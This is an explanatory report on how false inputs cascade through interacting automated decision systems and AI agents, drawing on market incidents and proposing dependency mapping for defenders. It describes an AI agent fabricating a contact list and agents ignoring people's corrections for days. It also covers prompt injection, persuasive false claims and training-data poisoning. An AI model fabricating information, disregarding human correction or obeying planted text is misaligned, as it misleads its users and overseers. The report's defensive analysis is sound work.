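# Influence operations against interacting automated decision systems: how attacks spread and how to defend against them

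## Systems that act on one another's outputs, and what it means to target them

An automated decision system is software that turns inputs into decisions or actions without a person approving each one. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, insurers use them to set premiums, and trading firms use them to buy and sell. Most follow the pipeline that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes. The software takes recorded facts about a case, uses them to compute a prediction, such as how likely a borrower is to repay, and compares the prediction with a threshold. Nobody knows the true outcome when the decision is made, so the quality of the decision is limited by the recorded facts and the formula that weighs them.

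Automated decision systems increasingly act on information from other software. For example, a trading program may read news summarised by a language model, and a security tool may import another company's verdict on a file. A decision ecosystem is a set of automated decision systems in which some use others' outputs as inputs. Its members often have different owners who have no dealings with each other. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on mixed networks of people and machines, from trading markets to Wikipedia, and argues that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of either group alone. Yet *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation.

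AI agents have widened the range of inputs such an ecosystem accepts. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can plan, act and read the results. A credit formula accepts a fixed set of fields, whereas an agent can read any web page it finds.

An influence operation is an effort to change a target's decisions by planting or arranging information. The phrase usually refers to campaigns aimed at people. When the target is a machine, the attacker needs an entry point, a place such as a web page or a public filing where an outsider can write something that a system in the ecosystem will read.

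### A false notice passes through four systems

In an invented example, a small foundry called Harrow sells castings to a pump maker. Someone who wants Harrow to lose business registers an account on a trade-notice site, which anyone can do, and posts a notice that Harrow may have to suspend deliveries because of a reported safety fault, although no fault exists.

A news summariser processes the notice, along with several hundred others that hour, and sends its subscribers one line, "Harrow faces a delivery suspension over a safety fault." The line omits the words "may" and "reported" and the name of the account. No editor checks it, and to an editor it would seem a passable summary of a document that exists.

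A ratings firm's software then gives Harrow a risk score from 0 to 100, weighting its payment record at 70% and the news summary at 30%. The 30% is the summary's trust weight, the share of influence that one system gives to another's output when producing its own. Before the notice, Harrow's payment risk was 20 and its news risk was 10, so the score was 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17. The summary raises the news risk to 90 and the score to 14 + 27 = 41. The data is neither missing nor malformed, so it doesn't prompt the firm's analysts to investigate.

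The pump maker's purchasing agent reads the score. It is instructed not to order from any supplier scoring above 35, so it gives next month's order to one of Harrow's competitors. The purchasing staff see a completed order at an acceptable price. A lender's model reads the same score, applies the same cut-off and halves Harrow's credit line, which the lender's staff see as one routine adjustment among many.

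If someone at the lender had doubts and called the pump maker, they would learn that the pump maker had pulled back too. Both decisions rest on a common upstream source, a single origin on which several apparently separate sources depend, so the pump maker's decision would sound like confirmation without being independent evidence. This sequence is a cascade, in which each system's altered output alters the decisions of the systems that read it. The attacker wrote to a notice site and did not interact directly with the two systems whose decisions did the damage.

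### How a claim loses its source and its doubts

Language models are known to drop hedges, as the summariser did with "may". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and measured whether each rewrite kept the original's level of certainty. When asked to report a scientific finding in the style of a newspaper, the models changed its certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. Most models raised it one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. When explicitly told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it roughly equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of the texts.

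How much the effect grows along a chain depends on the material. In the radiology sentences, one model had raised the certainty of 20% of the examples after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific findings, nearly all the change came at the first rewrite. Another language model judged these changes, and although its judgments tracked the average opinion of 129 human annotators fairly well, those annotators often disagreed with one another. Belem and colleagues did not test business news, so their percentages can't be used to predict what would happen with Harrow.

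Facts can be lost in the same way as doubts. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The share of factual questions it could still answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

Reducing the notice to a score removes any remaining qualifications, and no experiment is needed to show this. The number 41 cannot convey "reportedly". It also carries no provenance, meaning a verifiable record of who produced a piece of information and what has been done to it. The purchasing agent cannot discount the notice for coming from a week-old account, because it receives no information about the notice or the account.

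### Decisions that outrun the people checking them

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues use the case to argue more generally that competition pushes firms to adopt automated agents that act much faster than their human overseers, which leaves people less time to react when something goes wrong. Exchanges now rely on circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow automated action when it crosses a set limit.

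The systems' speed matters relative to how quickly someone checks their outputs. Harrow's ratings firm might update its scores only once a night, which is very slow compared with a stock exchange. But if the notice site takes two days to review a complaint, the order and the credit line will still be lost before anyone reads it. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth*, an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, observes that people pause and question, and that between machines "that buffer disappears".

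I would not lean too hard on the buffer even where it exists.

Hammond and colleagues give an example from 2003, when two people died aboard a British plane that US forces' automated missile defences had destroyed by mistake. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

### When an output comes back as an input

After losing one order and half its credit, Harrow starts paying its own suppliers late. Its payment risk rises from 20 to 50, and its next score is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62. The notice site then removes the false notice, and the news risk drops back to 10. The score falls to 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38, which is still above the cut-off of 35, so both decisions stand, now based on accurate data.

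*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes series, parallel and feedback connections. Systems connect in series when one's output is the next one's input, as with the summariser and the score. They connect in parallel when the same input enters two systems whose outputs then combine. For example, the purchasing agent and the lender's model both use the score, and both affect Harrow's finances. A feedback connection carries an output back to an earlier component.

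Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by what the decision changes:

- who comes forward for a decision at all (a sampling loop);
- the real characteristics of the person or firm (an individual loop);
- the recorded measurements of those characteristics (a feature loop);
- the data from which the model learns (a model loop);
- the outcome that the model was trying to predict (an outcome loop).

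In their example of an outcome loop, a model rates a borrower as high-risk, the lender charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. If the default then enters the training data, the original error looks like a correct prediction. A model loop can also hide a mistake, because a lender learns about repayment only from the loans it grants. If it wrongly refuses a firm, it never sees that the firm would have repaid.

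The classification comes from research on unfair bias, and most of its cases involve no outside attacker. Pagan and colleagues found that some loops reduce bias. The loop makes an error last only when the decision actually harms the thing being measured. If Harrow had had enough reserves to keep paying on time, the score would have returned to 17 once the notice came down.

### Break-ins, hidden commands and false claims

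In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker uses a stolen password or a software flaw to gain access that the owner never granted. Changing Harrow's score inside the ratings firm's database would be an intrusion, and it might leave an unexplained login or an altered record for an investigator to find.

Prompt injection requires no such access. It is text, in material an AI agent reads, that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction. A persuasion attack is a false claim, sent through a permitted channel, that changes a decision because the reader believes it. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent shopping for airline tickets. One web page contains a command to ignore cheaper sellers. Another offers a large refund that the seller does not intend to pay. A filter that looks for commands can detect the first attack but not the second, because a truthful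 seller could have written the same offer.

Injected commands and false claims also spread differently. A command planted in the Harrow notice could not reach the purchasing agent, because the agent receives only a number. The false claim does reach it, as a higher number. An injection can still start a cascade by making the summariser write something untrue, but the systems after the summariser then receive a false claim rather than a command.

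*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, similarly distinguishes hidden commands from content that corrupts an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands". It also describes "systemic traps", which exploit the way many agents react to one another, and calls these more theoretical than the better-studied kinds. Franklin has since said that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. Both statements can be true, because a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work.

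To test how readily models accept false claims, Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents, with an average of 71% in the finance scenarios. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates cover only misleading documents, so they don't distinguish a model that accepts false claims easily from one that passes on almost everything, true or false.

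An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of exposed systems, in which the attacker gets the intended result. It doesn't measure money lost or orders moved, and researchers differ on what counts as success. Schlichtkrull counts a document passed to the user as a success. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a "drift rate", the share of wrong verdicts among the cases where the agent gives a verdict. Suppose an agent faces 100 poisoned searches, answers 30 wrongly and 30 correctly, and declines to answer the rest. Its drift rate is 50%, although the attacker produced a wrong answer in only 30% of attempts.

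### Campaigns aimed at people and campaigns aimed at machines

Much of the public discussion of AI and influence operations concerns AI as the attacker's tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed think tank, whose website carried copied academic articles and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The intended readers were people. AI is also the attacker's tool in the simulations in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), where AI agents ran the campaign. Merely telling the agents which others shared their goals produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote.

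A machine-targeted campaign is meant to be read by software, whether a person or a machine writes it. Schlichtkrull cites fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human shoppers away and are meant to catch automated buyers. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes a much larger campaign, "Project 2026", in which a Kremlin-linked agency created thousands of fake websites and Wikipedia clones to influence search engines and chatbots. That description is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence for the details, and it does not establish how much the campaign changed any system's output.

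One operation can do both. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, warn that a compromised model can then mislead the people who rely on it. Disinformation aimed at people can also reach machines. OpenAI reports no automated system that used the sovereignty index, but a country ranking is the kind of data a risk model might import.

### Is this only input tampering under a new name?

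A security engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Programmers have long known that bad inputs give bad outputs, and researchers have studied poisoned data and deceptive inputs for years. Franklin and colleagues trace agent traps back to work on adversarial machine learning and web security. Spoofing in financial markets is an even older example, where a trader places orders, intending to cancel them, to mislead others about demand.

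The objection identifies the attack's components correctly, but "tampering" suggests that somebody altered a message or sent one without permission, and defences against tampering look for signs of that. The 2013 hoax that moved share prices required hijacking the Associated Press's Twitter account. Harrow's attacker, by contrast, used an open channel, a properly registered account and a valid message format. Checks on all three would pass, and a digital signature would prove only that the account holder had posted the notice.

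The influence framing raises two hard questions, whether the claim is true and which decisions depend on it. Schlichtkrull notes that true and false claims generally look alike on the surface, and that the best automated fact-checkers of the time judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Identifying the decisions that depend on a claim may require information from several companies, since the ratings firm does not necessarily know what its customers do with a score.

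A drawback of this framing is that "persuasion" reasonably describes what happens when a language model accepts a false refund offer, but it fits a risk formula badly. Harrow's score rose because the software multiplied 90 by 0.3, and a defender can change that multiplier without a theory of what machines believe.

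## Finding the common pattern in past incidents

Harrow is invented, but false inputs have travelled through real chains of software and people for years. Most of the well-recorded cases come from financial markets, where every trade has a time stamp. We reconstruct five incidents here: a hoax on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, an old bankruptcy story that sank United Airlines shares in 2008, a false headline about tariffs in 2025, a cryptocurrency lending scheme in 2022, and several years of trouble with shared verdicts among antivirus companies. For each, we ask what someone planted, who or what read it first, who acted on that reader's output, and how long correction took. We also identify which steps were human, because people did more in these incidents than most retellings suggest.

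### The Associated Press hoax

At 1:07 pm Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. There had been no explosions. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports phishing attempts on AP's network before the takeover. According to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013), an AP journalist wrote that a well-disguised phishing email had reached staff less than an hour earlier.

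Share prices fell for about two minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large US companies, dropped about 143 points, or 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* cites a Reuters estimate that the broader S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Oil also fell, while gold and the dollar rose, according to the Press Herald. AP soon announced from another account that hackers had taken over its main one, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine. Prices then recovered. One trader's charts, in the blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, show prices back at their earlier level within six minutes of the tweet.

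The usual explanation is that trading programs read the tweet and sold. A security executive told KQED that the algorithms picked up an alarming combination of words and traded without human intervention. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) also says that algorithms started the crash, but concedes that nobody knows the exact cause. Such programs existed. Fortune's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) describes news services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that scored words as good or bad for a company, and a supplier called Streambase that had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009.

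The timing is evidence against that explanation. According to Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, the tweet went out at 1:07:50 and the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds later. Most trading algorithms respond to data within milliseconds, and most respond only to specific news such as the monthly jobs figure. Fifteen seconds is closer to the time a person needs to read the tweet, believe it and place an order. Hunsader therefore told Fortune that people probably made the first trades, and that programs designed to follow the market then joined in. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, faster than in the 2010 flash crash.

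This is good evidence but not proof, because Hunsader inferred the human role from the delay, and a program that waited to see whether a message was spreading would also have started late. Twitter users repeated the hoax message 4,000 times in under five minutes. Hunsader also suspected that some programs had registered the bad news and sold faster because of it once prices began to fall. Still, the evidence better supports the view that people reacted first and programs followed, and that order changes what a defender should do. A firm that had kept Twitter out of its trading software would still have been exposed, because its programs read prices, which already reflected the hoax.

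Anyone could have checked the claim. DW notes that it never appeared on AP's own newswire, the feed that other news organisations rely on. The Conversation says the capital letter in "Explosions" and the use of the president's first name broke with AP's style, and criticises human traders for missing this. It also explains that trading programs don't wait for corroboration because the chance to profit may last a fraction of a second, so their designers build them to act before everyone else.

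### An old story with a new date

In the United Airlines case, software read the story first, and there is no known attacker. The airline had filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and emerged in 2006. Late on Saturday 6 September 2008, a link to an article about the 2002 filing appeared in the list of most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper.

*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's log of what happened next. At 10:17 pm Pacific time, Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search index, found no such link. At 10:36 it found one and fetched the article 19 seconds later. The article itself had no date, but the page around it displayed the current date, so Google News indexed a six-year-old story as new.

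The story stayed in the index for about 33 hours without any visible effect on the shares, though the market was closed for most of that time. On Monday morning a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter about troubled companies, searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the story. The reporter trusted the date and posted the news to Bloomberg, whose terminals traders use around the world. It appeared there under a present-tense headline, "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs", with nothing to suggest its age. The Los Angeles Times article *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* describes the sequence as "human error compounded computer error".

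United's shares fell from $12.17 to $3 as 15 million of them changed hands, according to Out-Law News (2008). Sources differ by ten minutes on when the Bloomberg posting went up, which is a large discrepancy in a crash this short. ABC7 New York gives 10:43 am, while the newspaper's owner, Tribune, gave 10:53 in a statement that Talking Biz News reprinted. Tribune's time looks right because the shares traded sharply lower for about 13 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008), and Nasdaq stopped trading at 11:06, according to Smith (2008) in *UAL ends lower after denying rumors*.

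When trading resumed about 90 minutes later, the shares regained nearly all of the loss, then slipped again to end the day down 11%. Other airline shares also fell that day, so it is hard to know how much of the 11% drop the story caused.

### A headline that its own effect confirmed

By 7 April 2025, US shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 am that day, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide".

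*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) traces how this became news. At 10:11 an X account with nearly 700 followers posted that, according to Hassett, Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. Two minutes later "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same claim. Dozens of other accounts with blue verification badges reshared it (Michigan Public, 2025), but a badge on X shows only that the owner pays for a subscription.

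The business channel CNBC was airing the claim by about 10:15, with an anchor promising to find out where it came from. An employee who wrongly believed that someone had confirmed it put it in an on-screen banner by 10:18, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters distributed the news at 10:20, citing CNBC. A trader could now see the claim on X, on television and on a newswire, but all three relied on the same headline. The website ForexLive had warned at 10:14, before the banner and the Reuters story appeared, that the headline's source was unclear.

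The S&P 500 rose by over 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain, according to Fortune (2025). CNBC broadcast the White House's denial at 10:33, 22 minutes after the first known post.

Prices had started to climb at 10:09, two minutes before that post. The small account's owner later wrote that trading desks had been sending the headline around since then. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the headline had seemed credible "given the market movement". The rumour may well have caused the price rise that led the owner to publish it, and publication pushed prices up further.

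Nobody has traced the headline's origin, so it could have been a plant, a misquotation or a guess. People passed it on at every step Czopek documents, and it is unknown how much of the buying was automated. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China. The headline was false about Hassett but nearly right about the policy, which makes it hard to classify for any system that sorts claims into true and false.

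### A loan against a price the borrower had moved

The cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets used software to lend automatically against the market value of a user's positions on the platform, so there was no editor or loan officer to deceive.

WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains how Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, borrowed over $100 million from the trading platform Mango in October 2022, effectively all the assets on the platform. Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite positions in a contract that tracks the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, so one position would gain if the price rose and the other if it fell. Eisenberg then bought large quantities of MNGO on three other trading platforms, which raised its price, and borrowed against the position that had gained. After that, Eisenberg sold tokens,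 the price fell, and the other position became collateral for more borrowing.

In a hypothetical case, a trader's position covering 10 million tokens gains $4 million when the price rises from 10 cents to 50 cents. If $1 million of buying moves the price that far and the software lends just half of the gain, the trader can borrow $2 million, twice what they spent. For any automated decision, an assessor can similarly compare what an attacker would have to spend to change the input with the value of what the decision releases.

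In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, in what the Justice Department called its first cryptocurrency open-market manipulation case. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, citing "insufficient evidence of falsity". Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, and its software had measured the collateral itself.

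Prosecutors have appealed. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued in a filing of 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide set conditions for borrowers. They also compared the algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans, since people controlled it and could pause it, as they did in response to the scheme. However the appeal turns out, the ruling gives operators a practical reason to write down their rules, which takes little effort, because the judge relied heavily on the absence of written rules.

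The case also fits poorly with the idea of a persuasion attack, which requires a false claim. The MNGO price accurately reflected real trades, so a check on the data's accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the price was a poor guide to what the tokens would be worth once the buying stopped.

### Verdicts copied between antivirus companies

Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them through services such as VirusTotal, which runs an uploaded file through many companies' scanners. With tens of thousands of new samples a day, no company can examine everything by hand, so a competitor's verdict is useful. Relying on that verdict also gives attackers a way to influence the company's own decisions.

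Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes a 2010 experiment in which the Russian company Kaspersky Lab tested how far a false verdict would spread. Kaspersky's staff created 20 harmless files, made their own product flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging those ten. A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same thing with one file, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

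ESET, a competitor of Kaspersky, thought the demonstration proved less than it seemed to. WeLiveSecurity (2010), ESET's blog, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that over-sensitive detection rules could explain some of the results without any copying. Kaspersky agreed that they probably did. Kaspersky's write-up also gives no results for the ten files its product did not flag, which were the obvious comparison. Even so, researchers from the two companies then wrote a joint note, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, which calls the spread of false verdicts between companies a major issue.

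Boris Sharov, chief executive of another rival, Dr.Web, described a similar experience to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). He said the company had sent testing laboratories slightly modified harmless files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later. Dr.Web never flagged them itself. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years before, but if his recollection is accurate, copying is the most likely reason for the increase.

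Meanwhile, somebody was exploiting the same weakness in real attacks. The Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) cited two anonymous former employees who alleged that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files, partly to punish companies that copied its work. According to the full text, carried by Lincoln Daily News, the alleged campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and reported that an unknown party had attacked it in the same way in 2012. Two anonymous sources are not enough to settle who was responsible, and Sharov was unconvinced, although he had strong commercial reasons to believe the story.

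The evidence that attacks took place is much stronger. In March 2013 Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, needed about six hours to find the reason. Someone had inserted bad code into a copy of a legitimate file, Microsoft had classified the copy as malicious, and its program then blocked the original because it looked similar. Batchelder's team eventually found thousands of doctored files. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, until it built filters for them. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Batchelder told the Microsoft team not to look for the culprit, because he thought the weakness lay in the industry's own systems, which "were based on trust".

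### Attacks, accidents and unexplained cases

Only the Mango loans and the doctored files clearly count as influence operations against machines, since in both somebody arranged information to produce a wrong automated decision. The AP hackers lied deliberately, but nobody has established that they meant to move share prices. KQED suggests spreading fear, disrupting the markets or causing embarrassment as possible motives, and The Conversation describes the market's reaction as probably an unforeseen side effect. The United story looks like an accident, and the origin of the tariff headline is unknown.

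The difference between accidental and deliberate false inputs matters much less for judging exposure than for judging how often attackers try. If an undated article can reach a system by accident, someone who publishes a misleading page on purpose can use the same path, so an assessor should record accidental false inputs as tests that took no effort to run. These five cases can't be used to estimate how often attackers try.

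### What an assessor should look for

| Incident | What entered | Route to the decision | Human steps before the decision | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP hoax, 2013 | False report from a hijacked account | Tweet, first sales, falling prices, trading programs | The hijacking and probably the first sales | Within minutes |
| United, 2008 | Old article under a new date | News index, search result, Bloomberg headline, traders | The search and the posting | About 33 hours unnoticed, then 13 minutes of heavy selling before the halt |
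| Tariff headline, 2025 | Distorted quotation of unknown origin | Trading desks, X, CNBC, Reuters, with prices as apparent proof | Every documented relay | 22 minutes from the first known post |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | Real trades that moved a price | Token price, lending software | Only the borrower's | After the loans |
| Doctored files, to 2013 | Altered copies of harmless files | Shared samples, antivirus engines, customers' computers | The doctoring | Six hours to diagnose one case, years for the whole problem |

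In every case a reader treated an input as already checked because it carried AP's name, a date on a newspaper's page or a competitor's verdict. Nobody had checked it, though the original was usually available. Traders could have looked at AP's wire, the newsletter's reporter could have called United, and CNBC could have replayed the Fox interview before it put up the banner. An assessor should look for inputs that a system accepts because of their source, then find out who can write to that source and whether anyone checks the original before the system acts.

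The systems often passed each other numbers or labels. Trading programs sold and Mango's software lent in response to prices, and antivirus products blocked files in response to verdicts. An inventory that lists only news feeds and documents will miss some of the most important connections. In Harrow's case, it would include the news summary but omit the risk score.

The assessor should also ask what would undo the decision. Share prices recover because other traders profit by buying shares that have become too cheap, although anyone who sold United at $3 still took the loss. No comparable group profits from reversing a loan or a cancelled order.

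### What these cases leave open about AI agents

The software known to have acted in these incidents followed links, scored words, compared files or applied a lending formula. None of it was an AI agent. Some firms may have been using language models to read the news by April 2025, but the published accounts of the tariff headline don't mention any.

An agent might do better than the older software by looking for the story on AP's wire, or by noticing that an article about United describes events from 2002. It could also do worse by writing a fluent summary that hides the missing date, or by obeying an instruction in the page, which the older software could not do. The five cases don't indicate which result is more likely, and none of them involved prompt injection.

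These incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because journalists wrote about them for their large, sudden and public effects. A false headline that traders ignored would have left little trace, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the ones that worked. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed, which is more worrying for anyone defending a chain like Harrow's. The Dow's fall was on every trading screen within seconds, but no chart would show that a purchasing agent had stopped ordering from a small foundry.

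## Mapping which systems read which and where outsiders can write

A company can look for dependencies like the purchasing agent's before anyone exploits them. It draws a map of which systems read which and marks the places where an outsider can write. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) gives similar advice in *Securing Agentic AI*, where it suggests mapping an agent's workflow to find the points an attacker could exploit. The approach works for any automated decision, with or without AI, and has five steps:

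1. List every automated decision and the action that follows from it.
2. Trace each input back to the place where someone or something first recorded it.
3. Write down who can add to that place or change what is there.
4. Mark every output that later returns as an input.
5. Mark every action that nobody can undo, or that the company can't undo alone.

### From each decision back to its origins

Starting from decisions helps identify inputs that people don't usually think of as information, such as Harrow's risk score. Simple formulas belong on the list too, because information flows continuously between AI and non-AI systems, according to a warning from the "Five Eyes" security agencies quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

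An AI agent needs several entries on the map because it can take in information at several points. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) lists an agent's parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A false claim that an agent saved to its memory last month can affect today's decision, even if everything it reads today is accurate.

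Harrow's score originates in the payment records and the trade notice, so a trace that stops at the ratings firm's name is incomplete. The pump maker's exposure depends on who can write those records and that notice.

Some connections don't appear in any system diagram. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file both can open. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. Companies they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, but employees' agents could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

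In mid-2025, a shared file spread a false belief among agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies work together online. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it was not real. To find the error, someone had to trace the belief to the file and then check who had made the file and from what.

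Taint tracing can check a map by labelling untrusted data when it enters and following the label through each system. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, notes in its summary of CSA's advice that owners can use it alongside threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might get in. Taint tracing requires every system along the way to pass the label on, but a bare number, such as a risk score of 41, can't carry one.

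### Write access, loops and actions that can't be undone

The map should show who can write to each place: everyone, anyone who registers, known business partners or only staff. It should also show whether writers can edit an entry after publishing it, and how much weight the next system gives that entry.

To find loops, an assessor can list what each action changes and check whether any input on the map measures it. For example, the lender's cut to Harrow's credit changes how promptly Harrow pays, which the ratings firm measures.

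Many actions are reversible only if another company agrees. By the time someone tries to cancel an agent's order, the supplier may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the owner has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cautious assessor would mark any such order as irreversible unless the contract includes a cancellation period.

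If all four companies in Harrow's case cooperated, their finished map might look like this:

| Output or decision | Inputs | Who can write at the origin | Where the output returns | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summary (news company) | Trade notices | Anyone who registers an account | Nowhere known | The company can correct it, but subscribers may already have acted |
| Risk score (ratings firm) | Payment record, 70%; news summary, 30% | Suppliers who report Harrow's payments; anyone with a notice-site account | Into Harrow's payment record, through the two decisions below | Yes, at the next update |
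| Next month's order (pump maker) | Risk score, cut-off 35 | The same people | Lower income may make Harrow pay late | Not without the competitor's agreement |
| Credit line (lender) | Risk score, cut-off 35 | The same people | Less cash makes Harrow pay late | The lender can restore it, but late payments stay on record |

Anyone who registers on the notice site can reach the decisions in the last two rows. The map shows only that this is possible. How often software repeats what outsiders write has to be measured, and calculating how far a claim will spread starts with the trust weights.

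### What one owner can see

Four companies would rarely pool their information like this. How much of the map a single owner can draw depends on the rules that bind the other companies, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. It can read all the logs and ask any team what its software uses, so in principle it can draw the whole map, but the record of one task may be spread across several agents' logs.

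Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules that they agree among themselves or that a platform sets. Each owner knows who the other participants are but can't inspect how their agents are built or configured, and its logs cover only its own systems. The rules can fill some of these gaps, for example by requiring participants to keep shared logs or to map together what data passes between them. Reid and colleagues propose the joint map as a way to meet privacy obligations, but it would also help to show which outside sources each participant relies on.

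**Open environments** have no central authority. An agent's owner may not know who runs the agent it interacts with, what that agent is trying to achieve, or whether it is an agent at all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

One decision can depend on all three tiers. The pump maker governs its own purchasing agent, has a contract with the ratings firm, and has no relationship with whoever posts on the notice site. Working alone, it could fill in only the third row of the table. It could fill in much of the second row by contractually requiring the ratings firm to name its data suppliers. The top row might remain blank. An assessor should therefore assign a tier to each connection rather than to the company as a whole. The tier will also affect who can order a halt.

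Reid and colleagues analyze only agents that use language models. But their tiers depend on who can inspect and instruct whom, so the tiers apply equally well to a scoring formula.

### Three routes between strangers

In open environments, Reid and colleagues describe three routes by which false or malicious content can travel between agents that have no direct relationship.

In the **infrastructure** route, an attacker compromises something many agents depend on, such as a directory of tools or the language model itself. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Boisvert and colleagues in which poisoning a small share of a model's training examples planted a hidden behaviour that survived later training. Every company that builds an agent on such a model inherits the behaviour.

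The **social** route depends on trust. One organisation's agent sends a request to another's, and the receiving agent treats it as legitimate. Antivirus companies that copied each other's verdicts were exposed in a similar way, although no language models were involved.

In the **signal** route, agents affect each other without exchanging messages. Many of them watch the same price or reputation score, and each one's action changes the number that the next one reads. During the AP hoax, falling share prices spread the effect of the false report to trading programs that may never have read the tweet.

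Each route requires a different addition to the map. Shared tools and models need their own entries, with lines to everything that uses them. To map trust, the assessor should record which requests an agent accepts without checking. Prices and scores need entries even when companies don't send them to each other, because otherwise two firms that react to the same number will look unconnected.

### A compromised tool in a shared registry

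A tool here is a service that an agent can call, such as a translation program. Agents can find tools in public registries and connect to them without a contract. Reid and colleagues work through a hypothetical attack on a popular volunteer-maintained server that hosts tools for market data, translation and looking up regulations. The server's operator doesn't know which agents will connect, and the agents' owners don't know one another.

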